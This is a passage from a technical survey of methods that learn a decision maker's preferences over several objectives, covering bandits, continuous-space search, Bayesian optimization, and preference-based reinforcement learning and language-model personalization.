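With six objectives, monotonicity rules out only three or four of the 20 arms. The waiting period of ten pulls in these tests allows at most 45 questions in 500 pulls, fewer than the 83 coefficients of the simulated users' polynomial utilities. GUTS can find the best of 20 arms without learning every coefficient, but with more objectives it learns less about other vectors from each answer. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and φ is 0.25, the correlation between the utilities of two vectors a typical distance apart falls from 0.51 with two objectives to 0.14 with six.

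The last two columns concern the method of Reymond and colleagues. With two objectives, their 100 particles are about 0.01 apart, and the table shows how many particles are needed to keep that spacing with more objectives. A computer can update 171,700 probabilities quickly, but MCBUL has to do so after every simulated answer, in up to 100,000 simulations per decision.

MCBUL's search tree also has a branch for every arm. With 20 arms and two objectives, a single pull can lead to 20 × 100 = 2,000 beliefs. With four objectives, it can lead to 200,000, twice the number of simulations, so the search could hardly get beyond the first step. Reymond and colleagues suggest concentrating the particles on plausible weights, and starting the search with a few arms and gradually adding more. Both could help with hundreds of arms, but in a continuous space the learner would still need a way to decide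 which plans to add.

This exponential growth is in computation, and a different representation avoids it when utility is linear. Logistic regression needs only d weights, and the number of questions in Shao and colleagues' method grows only slightly faster than d. Their guarantee about the final policy weakens much faster as d increases. The bound on lost utility can contain a factor of (√d + 1)^(d + 14/3), which rises from about 360 with two objectives to about 540,000 with six. A variant reduces these factors to about 4.5 and 49, but one of its settings depends on ε, which the learner has to estimate. Both bounds also grow with the cube root of ε, so guaranteeing a loss ten times smaller requires a user who notices differences a thousand times smaller.

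### Dividing a continuous space into regions

If plans with similar settings have similar results, the learner can pool its data across them. Bubeck, Munos and colleagues (2010), in *X-Armed Bandits*, do this for a single objective. Their algorithm, hierarchical optimistic optimization (HOO), starts with the whole space as one region and keeps halving the regions in which it pulls arms. A pull counts as evidence about every region that contains the arm. Each region has an optimistic score:

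average reward + √(2 ln n / N) + ν·ρʰ

Here n is the total number of pulls, N is the number in this region, and h is the number of halvings that produced it. The user sets ν and ρ in advance. The last term allows for arms in the region that are better than the ones pulled so far. If both halves of a region have lower scores than the region itself, HOO lowers the region's score to the higher of the two halves' scores. Then, starting from the whole space, it repeatedly moves to the half with the higher score until it reaches a region it has not yet explored, and pulls an arm there. The regions become very small around promising settings and stay large elsewhere.

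HOO assumes a known bound on how quickly the reward can fall as one moves away from the best arm. The assumption is looser around worse arms, where the reward may even jump.

If the reward changes at most in proportion to distance and there is only one parameter, halving a region also halves the allowance ν·ρʰ. With ten parameters, each halving shortens only one side of the region, so ρ has to be about 0.93 and the allowance shrinks by only 7%. Halving all ten sides divides the region into 1,024 parts.

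No other way of dividing the space avoids this in general. *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits* (2026) cites a lower bound for rewards that change at most in proportion to distance, under which worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T^((D+1)/(D+2)). The last column below shows the factor by which the number of pulls must increase to halve the average regret per pull at that rate.

| Parameters | Growth of regret | Pulls to halve average regret |
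|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.67 | 8 times as many |
| 2 | T^0.75 | 16 times |
| 5 | T^0.86 | 128 times |
| 10 | T^0.92 | 4,096 times |

Bubeck and colleagues identify an exception. If the reward has a finite number of peaks and the learner knows how the reward falls off around them, total regret over T pulls grows only about as fast as √T for any number of parameters, so halving the average regret takes about four times as many pulls. But the constant factor can be huge. With a parabolic peak and ten parameters, their analysis can involve as many as 64⁵, or about a billion, near-optimal regions of a given size.

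The exception also requires the right settings. If the learner assumes only that the reward changes in proportion to distance, its regret bound for the same parabolic peak grows as T^0.86, the same rate as in the worst case with five parameters. The researchers call the choice critical and acknowledge that it may be difficult because the user does not know the reward function.

Unknown preferences add to this difficulty. The function to maximize is u(µ(x)), where x is the plan's settings, so its smoothness depends on a utility function the learner is still estimating. If the director has a hard limit on response time, a tiny change in the settings can make an excellent plan unacceptable.

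In *Multi-Objective X-Armed Bandits*, Van Moffaert, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues extended HOO to several objectives. Each region has a set of optimistic vectors instead of one score, and the algorithm discards the dominated ones. At each split, it picks one of these vectors at random and moves to the half that the vector came from. This spreads the pulls along the whole Pareto front. The algorithm collects no preferences from the decision maker, who still has to choose from the front afterwards.

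The researchers tested the algorithm only with two objectives and one or two parameters. On a simple function of one parameter, nearly all pulls were close to the Pareto front after 500 rounds. A more realistic test simulated a wet clutch, an oil-filled clutch for heavy vehicles that should engage both quickly and smoothly. Its control signal has four adjustable parameters, which they reduced to two. After 5,000 rounds, about 55% of pulls were close to the front, compared with almost none for random choices, but the algorithm had not converged.

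Small changes in the clutch's settings caused large jumps in its results, so the smoothness assumption may fail even with two parameters. If "close" meant within a distance of 0.2, as it did on the simple function, the standard was loose, because the clutch objectives ranged from 0 to 1.

*Pareto Active Learning with Gaussian Processes and Adaptive Discretization* (Nika and Bozgan, 2020) combines this kind of splitting with a Gaussian process over the designs, so the learner also gains information about neighbouring regions from a measurement. The paper gives two kinds of bound on the number of measurements, one of which depends on the dimension of the design space.

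### What a person can compare

The decision maker has to understand the questions, no matter how the learner finds its policies. Shao and colleagues point out that a list of states and actions would mean little to most people, who could not judge a car's safety from a list of its turns. They propose showing at most d + 1 weighted trajectories whose weighted average return exactly equals the policy's value vector.

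In their example, the drive to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours when there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. The drive averages 54 minutes, so a linear utility favours driving. But a traveller who sees the three-hour trip may choose the subway to be sure of catching her flight. She would then be judging single results, and a learner with a linear model would wrongly treat her answer as a judgement about averages.

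These displays also grow with the number of objectives. With the eleven objectives of the Amsterdam traffic study, a policy could need 12 trajectories with 11 numbers each, so a question comparing two policies could contain 264 numbers, compared with 22 for two value vectors. Showing a few randomly sampled runs would take fewer numbers, but Shao and colleagues warn that the sample would probably leave out rare events such as crashes.

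The Amsterdam experts took about ten seconds to answer a question with 22 numbers, so they may have looked at only some of them. If they did, the learner would underestimate how much they cared about the ones they skipped.

These methods also assume that someone has already chosen the objectives. Peschl and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had applied interactive multi-objective learning mainly to bandits and had not studied it in full reinforcement learning. They think this is because researchers usually write the reward functions by hand and find much of the resulting Pareto front interesting.

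Their own method learns some of the objectives from demonstrations. In one of their simulations, a robot earned a hand-written reward for each package it delivered, but the reward did not account for the vases in its path. Policies that gave more weight to deliveries broke more vases. If vases are not among the objectives, two policies that differ only in how many they break have the same value vector, so comparing value vectors cannot reveal which one the decision maker would prefer.

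## Methods that learn preferences while searching continuous policy spaces

When there are too many policies to list, a learner can still predict how an untried policy will perform from the results of similar ones. Bayesian optimization does this for systems that are slow or expensive to test. It fits a model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far, uses the model to score untried policies, tests one with a high score, and updates the model.

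If the decision maker's preferences are unknown, the method needs one model to predict the value vector of an untried design from its settings and another to predict how much she would like that vector. The second can be any of the utility models described earlier, because she still compares value vectors.

### Bayesian optimization with a learned utility

Astudillo and Frazier (2019), in *Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning*, give the example of a cancer patient who cares about efficacy, side effects and cost. A slow simulator predicts all three for any treatment, and the aim is to find the treatment she would like best. Their method has five steps:

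1. Test a few designs chosen at random.
2. Pick two tested designs at random and ask the decision maker which value vector she prefers.
3. Update the posterior over her utility function.
4. Test the design with the highest expected improvement, and update the model of the results.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget for tests runs out. Then let her choose from all the tested designs that no other tested design dominates.

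Only her final choice counts, so this is a continuous version of best-arm identification. The expected improvement of a design x is

EI(x) = E[max(0, u(µ(x)) − maxᵢ u(µ(xᵢ)))]

where the xᵢ are the designs tested so far. The average is over both unknowns, what x would deliver and what she likes.

Suppose the learner has tested two designs, with value vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The decision maker's utility is linear and, given the learner's information, her weight on the first objective is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. With either weight, the better of the two designs is worth 0.66 to her. For simplicity, suppose the learner also has the value vectors of two untested designs.

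| Untested design | Improvement if her weight is 0.7 | Improvement if it is 0.3 | Expected improvement | Improvement at the average weight, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.2) | 0.065 | 0 | 0.0325 | 0.075 |
| (0.68, 0.68) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

A learner that relied on the average weight would test the balanced design, which seems to offer an improvement of 0.18 but actually offers 0.02. A learner that uses expected improvement tests the specialized design instead. After that test, the mirror image (0.2, 0.95) has an expected improvement of 0.0325, compared with 0.01 for the balanced design, so the learner tests it next. The decision maker can then choose a design worth 0.725 to her, whichever weight she has.

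This reasoning holds only if she makes the final choice. If the learner had to choose for her, the balanced design would be the better choice, because it is certain to be worth 0.68, while (0.95, 0.2) is worth 0.575 on average.

To calculate the expected improvement, the learner draws utility functions and value vectors from the two posteriors and averages the results. Astudillo and Frazier prove that these draws also give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected improvement, so an optimizer can follow it towards better designs from several starting points. They used utility families with a few parameters because this search is slow when the utility functions are drawn from a Gaussian process.

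They tested the method on five problems:

| Problem | Design settings | Objectives | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ1a, a standard test function | 6 | 2 | linear |
| DTLZ2, a standard test function | 5 | 4 | closeness to one of eight ideal vectors |
| VLMOP3, a standard test function | 2 | 3 | exponential, with unknown aversion to risk |
| Trading strategy | 3 | 2 | highest return within an unknown risk limit |
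| Ambulance bases | positions of 3 bases | 5 | weighted shares of fast and slow responses |

Over 50 to 100 runs per problem, expected improvement clearly beat random search and ParEGO, a popular multi-objective method that does not learn preferences. On every problem except DTLZ2, it also beat a version that used Thompson sampling.

Asking questions helped on every problem except the ambulance bases. In that problem, a small region of designs was good for a wide range of utility functions, so the learner could find a good design without knowing the decision maker's utility function. An ambulance service might therefore check how much its best plan depends on the director's priorities before asking her any questions.

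These were favourable conditions. The simulated users never made a mistake, and the researchers drew the users' utilities from the learner's prior. No problem had more than six settings, counting two coordinates per ambulance base, and Astudillo and Frazier intended the method for fewer than 20. A plan with ten settings is within that range, but a neural network has far more settings than the method was meant to handle.

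### Choosing better questions

Picking the pairs at random wastes some of the decision maker's answers, and Astudillo and Frazier left better ways to choose them to future work. In *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022) designed rules for choosing the pairs and tested them in simulations. The learner alternates between asking the decision maker a series of pairwise questions, which she answers in real time, and running experiments guided by what it has learned about her utility.

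An alternating method would suit someone who can spare half an hour between overnight experiments. It also lets early answers guide later tests, which was the advantage of spreading questions over time in Reymond and colleagues' bandit experiments. The neural-network ensemble of Wang, Branke and Poloczek, described earlier, is a utility model for this kind of method.

Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, choose the question whose answer should reveal most about the weights w in her utility function. They measure this by

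information = H[answer] − E_w[H[answer | w]]

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Suppose every plausible w gives her a 50% chance of choosing either vector. Her answer is then unpredictable but reveals nothing about w. Both terms are one bit, so the question is worth zero. Now suppose half of the plausible weights give her a 95% chance of choosing the first vector and the other half give her a 5% chance. The answer is just as hard to predict, but the second term falls to 0.29 bits, so the question is worth 0.71.

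### Asking which objective to improve

Ozaki and colleagues also introduced the improvement request, in which the decision maker looks at one value vector and names the objective she most wants to improve. They take her answer to mean that, apart from some noise, her utility rises faster with that objective than with any other.

The usefulness of such a request depends on the form of her utility. If it is linear, the slopes are the weights and never change, so she would name the same objective every time. Ozaki and colleagues mainly use the Chebyshev utility:

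u(µ) = minᵢ (µᵢ / wᵢ)

The weights are positive and add up to one. The utility depends only on the objective with the lowest value relative to its weight. With equal weights, (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.8 and both (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) score 0.2, so the balanced arm can be the best choice, which it never is under a linear utility. More generally, every Pareto-optimal vector is best for some choice of weights.

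Suppose the decision maker sees (0.5, 0.3) and asks for an improvement in the second objective. Then 0.3/w₂ must be less than 0.5/w₁, so w₁ is below 0.625. With five objectives, a single request gives four such inequalities, one for each objective she did not name, while a pairwise comparison gives only her preference between two vectors.

In simulations on a benchmark function and on tuning machine-learning models, the method did better than baselines such as Bayesian optimization without preference information. The simulated decision makers all had Chebyshev utilities, the same family the learner assumed. They also almost never made a mistake in an improvement request, because the noise was only 0.1, while the utility's slope is 1/wᵢ (always above one) for the objective that is furthest behind and zero for the others.

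A real person is most likely to name the wrong objective when two are about equally far behind, but this noise model does not make errors more common then. For a smooth utility, the units would also matter, because measuring response time in seconds instead of minutes makes the utility's slope with respect to response time 60 times smaller, even though the decision maker's preferences have not changed.

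### Comparing policies in a known Markov decision process

Shao and colleagues study policies that make a sequence of decisions in a known Markov decision process, a model of states, actions and next-state probabilities. Each action earns a vector of non-negative rewards, one per objective, and a policy's value vector is its expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

Their algorithm, whose number of questions depends on the number of objectives d but not on the number of policies, has four steps:

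1. For each objective, compute the policy that is best on that objective alone. Ask the decision maker to compare these d policies, and keep the winner as a benchmark.
2. Look for directions in which none of the chosen value vectors points, and add the policy that goes furthest in one of them. Repeat until no such direction is left. This step requires no questions.
3. For each added policy, find how its utility compares with the benchmark's. To do this, mix the better of the two policies with doing nothing until the decision maker cannot tell the mixture from the other policy.
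4. Solve a set of linear equations for her weights, and compute the best policy for them.

In the earlier example, the decision maker's weights were 0.6 and 0.4, and the two policies had value vectors (10, 2) and (4, 8). If these are the best policies for the first and second objectives, respectively, she prefers the first, so it becomes the benchmark. The direction at right angles to (10, 2) is (−0.196, 0.981), so the learner looks for the policy with the largest −0.196µ₁ + 0.981µ₂, and (4, 8) scores 7.06. The learner then gets the ratio 0.8125 from the questions about mixtures and uses it to calculate the weights.

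The benchmark has to be reasonably good for the decision maker, because ratios to a policy worth almost nothing would be very inaccurate. At least one of the d objectives contributes 1/d or more of the best policy's utility, so the policy that maximizes this objective must be worth at least that much to her. The winner of step 1 is therefore worth at least 1/(2d) of the best policy's utility, as long as the smallest difference she notices is not too large.

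So few questions are enough because the learner can mix a policy with doing nothing, which lets it ask about value vectors that are not on any fixed list. Shao and colleagues point out that if a learner can compare only items from a fixed list, the number of comparisons may have to grow in proportion to the length of the list, even when utility is linear.

Doing nothing must be worth zero on every objective, and all rewards must be non-negative. This assumption is awkward for an ambulance service that wants to save fuel, because keeping every vehicle parked is the best policy on that objective. The director might also find it hard to compare one plan to a gamble with an 81% chance of another plan and a 19% chance of no ambulances at all.

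The policy search takes less computation per person when several people use the system. Step 2 depends on a person's answers only through the choice of benchmark, so the learner runs it at most d times across all users. With three objectives and 100 users, the learner solves at most 121 single-objective problems, compared with up to 1,000 if it started again for each person.

### Showing trajectories instead of numbers

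A question can also show each policy as the weighted set of at most d + 1 runs described earlier. Comparing a single run from each policy would not be enough, because a policy that produces either very good or very bad runs can look better or worse than a consistently mediocre one, depending on which run the decision maker sees.

With 100 states and 50 steps, there could be 100⁵⁰ possible runs, which is too many to list. The algorithm starts with runs of one step and values each by its reward so far plus the expected reward from the remaining steps. It keeps at most d + 1 of them, with new probabilities that leave the average value vector unchanged. It then extends each run by one step in every possible way, reduces the set to at most d + 1 again, and repeats this until the runs are complete. With three objectives and 100 states, it handles at most 400 runs at once.

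The selected runs preserve the policy's average but not its spread. For example, if a policy with one objective earns 0, 5 or 10 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, the algorithm may show a single run worth 5, or two equally likely runs worth 0 and 10. Someone who dislikes risk, like the airport traveller in the earlier example, would judge these two selections very differently.

The theory also assumes that the user never makes a mistake. Suppose that, in the example, she wrongly says she prefers a 75% chance of the first policy to the second policy. The search then covers only chances below 75%, although the right answer is about 82%. It stops only when she cannot tell the two options apart, so it never stops if her later answers are correct. Shao and colleagues support the method with proofs rather than experiments. They suggest learning the Markov decision process first when it is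 unknown, which would add another source of error.

### Learning the objectives from demonstrations

In 2022, Peschl and colleagues applied interactive multi-objective learning to neural-network policies with roughly 100,000 weights. Their method, MORAL, learns objectives from demonstrations, then learns from comparisons how to weight them.

To learn an objective, MORAL trains a policy to imitate a demonstrator and a second network to distinguish the imitation from the original, then derives a reward function from the second network. The reward vector consists of the reward functions learned from several demonstrators and any reward the designer has written by hand. MORAL divides each learned reward by the total that the imitating policy earns, because a single answer about rewards measured on a large scale could otherwise rule out most of the possible weights.

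The second stage repeats three steps:

1. Average the weights under the current posterior, and train the policy for a while on the weighted sum of the rewards.
2. Collect pairs of runs during this training, and keep the pair that seems most informative.
3. Ask which run is better, and update the posterior with the logistic model described earlier.

MORAL keeps training one policy as the average weights change, so unlike GUTS, it does not need to find a new best policy for every utility draw. However, it does not try out behaviour that would be best under other plausible weights.

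The rule for picking a pair can favor uninformative comparisons. It maximizes the smaller of the two expected reductions in the posterior, one for each possible answer. These add up to one, so the rule prefers pairs for which the average predicted chance of each answer is closest to 50%. Two identical runs would get the highest possible score, although the answer would reveal nothing about the decision maker's preferences. The information measure used by Ozaki and colleagues would give them a score of zero.

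### MORAL's two gridworld tests

The first test uses a 6 × 6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The robot has 75 steps and receives a handwritten reward for each step it spends at the extinguisher. MORAL used 50 demonstrations by another program to learn the objective of saving people. The simulated user preferred the run that saved more people. If runs tied, it preferred the one with more time at the extinguisher.

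Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, an older method that learns a single reward function directly from comparisons.

| | MORAL | Single learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| People saved, out of 6 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Steps at the extinguisher | 40.1 | 12.3 |
| Questions | 25 | 1,000 |
| Training steps, in millions | 6 | 12 |

MORAL used a fortieth as many questions as the older method and spent over three times as long at the extinguisher. But it started with the extinguisher reward and the demonstrations, so it only had to learn how to weigh two known rewards. The older method had to learn from comparisons alone that people and fire mattered. The experiment shows how much it helps to have the objectives in advance, but it is weaker evidence of how well MORAL chooses its questions.

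In the second test, a robot on a 16 × 16 grid could deliver packages, help people and clean tiles. The simulated user wanted the amounts of each to match a given ratio, such as 3:1:1. She therefore liked amounts of 3, 1 and 1 as much as 9, 3 and 3, and an extra delivery could make her worse off. A linear utility cannot represent such preferences, but with 25 questions per run, most of the policies came close to the ratio.

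In another check on the same grid, both demonstrators avoided breaking vases, and the simulated user always preferred the run that broke more vases. The robot still learned to break fewer, because no combination of the two learned rewards favours breaking them. Peschl and colleagues see this as protection against malicious users, but it would also prevent a well-meaning user from correcting a mistake that all the demonstrators share.

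The other check replaced some answers with random ones. Replacing 10% of them, which makes about 5% of all answers wrong, sharply increased the mismatch with the user's ratio. The earlier estimate of the error rate for Kingsley's students was slightly higher, at roughly 7%, so real people's errors could noticeably reduce performance. Even with 30% random answers, the questions MORAL chose did slightly better than randomly chosen questions answered without errors.

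### Letting the user pick a policy during training

In the master's thesis *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, Zeng (2025) still described research on interactive multi-objective reinforcement learning as very limited. Zeng's method trains a group of neural-network policies with different weights on the objectives, without modelling the user's utility. After every round of training, the user picks her favourite from the undominated policies. The algorithm then continues only with policies that are at least nearly as good as her choice on every objective.

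Zeng tested the method on two simulated control tasks. In one, a car has to climb a hill quickly without using much fuel. In the other, a robot called HalfCheetah has to run fast without large movements. The simulated user always picked the policy closest to a fixed target. The table shows how many of five runs reached the target before time ran out, with and without the user's choices.

| Task and target | With the user's choices | Without them |
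|---|---|---|
| Car, balanced | 5 | 5 |
| Car, fast | 5 | 0 |
| Car, low fuel use | 5 | 3 |
| HalfCheetah, balanced | 3 | 5 |
| HalfCheetah, fast | 1 | 4 |
| HalfCheetah, small movements | 5 | 1 |

Overall, 24 of 30 runs succeeded with the user's choices and 18 without them, but the benefit depended heavily on the task. Focusing on one region saves training when the target is at an extreme and easy to reach. On HalfCheetah, the search often got stuck, and the simulated user picked the same policy round after round. The limits probably contribute by excluding policies that have to get worse on one objective before they improve overall. Zeng suggests relaxing the limits when progress stops. A real user might also notice the problem and pick a different policy.

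### Learning the objectives from comparisons

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses comparisons to learn the objectives themselves. Each comparison comes with a stated set of weights. For example, the question might be which of two drives is better if speed counts for 70% and safety for 30%. The answers are used to train a reward model with one output per objective, and a single policy that takes the weights as an input.

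A policy that accepts any weights does not by itself help a decision maker who cannot state hers. But once trained, it could greatly reduce the computation needed to learn them, because a Thompson-sampling learner could enter each new draw of the weights into the same network instead of training a new policy.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, do not ask for weights. Their expert can prefer either of two runs, call them equally good, or call them incomparable because each is better in some way. Many methods discard incomparable pairs, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence of a conflict between objectives. If δ is the difference between the runs' utility vectors, each answer has a score:

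| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First run is better | (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2 |
| Second run is better | −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γ · √d · (standard deviation of the δᵢ) + β |

The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, a run that is ahead by 3 on both of two objectives has an 84% probability of winning. If it is ahead by 3 on one and behind by 3 on the other, there is a 94% probability that the expert calls the runs incomparable.

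Drago and colleagues prove that any model with the right behaviour in extreme cases leads to a non-convex fitting problem when there are two or more objectives. Fitting the model can therefore get stuck in a local minimum, which cannot happen with Chu and Ghahramani's utility model. The number of objectives also has to be known in advance.

This approach addresses a different problem from the bandit methods. Its experts mostly state a preference when one run is better on every objective, so their answers help recover the objectives and the Pareto front. The ambulance director can choose between two plans even when neither dominates the other, and those are the choices that reveal her trade-off.

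### One person's weights over several reward models

For language models, the options are all the responses a model could write. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) scores each response with several base reward functions φ₁, …, φ_J, which all users share. A person's own reward is a weighted sum:

r = λ₁φ₁ + … + λ_Jφ_J

The base rewards act as the value vector, and the λs are her weights. Once the base rewards are fixed, learning her preferences is much like the linear-utility problem described earlier, with a few coefficients to estimate instead of a whole reward model. She can judge the text itself, without ever looking at a value vector.

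With only five samples from a new user, the personalized reward model did better than a standard one. In a test with real users, personalized answers from GPT-4o beat its default answers 67% of the time. This is encouraging, but default answers are a weak baseline because they are written for everyone, and the win rate does not measure how close the learned weights were to the best weights for each user.

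The method depends on finding good base rewards. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) examines when preference data suffice to identify the shared reward directions that matter for decisions, and its subtitle describes user diversity as necessary and sufficient. The need for diversity makes sense because if everyone in the data weighted helpfulness and brevity the same way, their answers would reveal only that one combination, and the learner could not adapt to a new user who cares more about brevity.

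*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) presents UserAlign, which generates a pool of responses and then asks the user pairwise questions to find the one she likes best. Because UserAlign chooses from a finite list instead of searching the whole space of responses, its result can be no better than the best response in the pool. The paper suggests using the answers to guide what the model generates next. UserAlign also starts over with each new request, although earlier answers could reduce the number of questions.

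The table compares the main methods in this section.

| Method | Policy space | Source of the objectives | Form of utility | Question | Did real people answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astudillo and Frazier | designs with 2 to 6 settings | given | known family, a few parameters | two value vectors | no |
| Lin and colleagues | continuous designs | given | learned from comparisons | two value vectors | no |
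| Ozaki and colleagues | continuous designs | given | Chebyshev | two value vectors, or which objective to improve | no |
| Shao and colleagues | all policies in a known Markov decision process | given | linear | two policies, or two weighted sets of runs | no, proofs only |
| Peschl and colleagues | neural networks | demonstrations and a handwritten reward | linear | two runs | no |
| Zeng | neural networks | given | none learned | favourite from a set of policies | no |
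| Drago and colleagues | policies in a Markov decision process | learned from comparisons | several utilities, not combined | two runs, with "incomparable" allowed | no, theory |
| *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* | language-model responses | shared base rewards | linear | a few samples of the user's preferences | yes |
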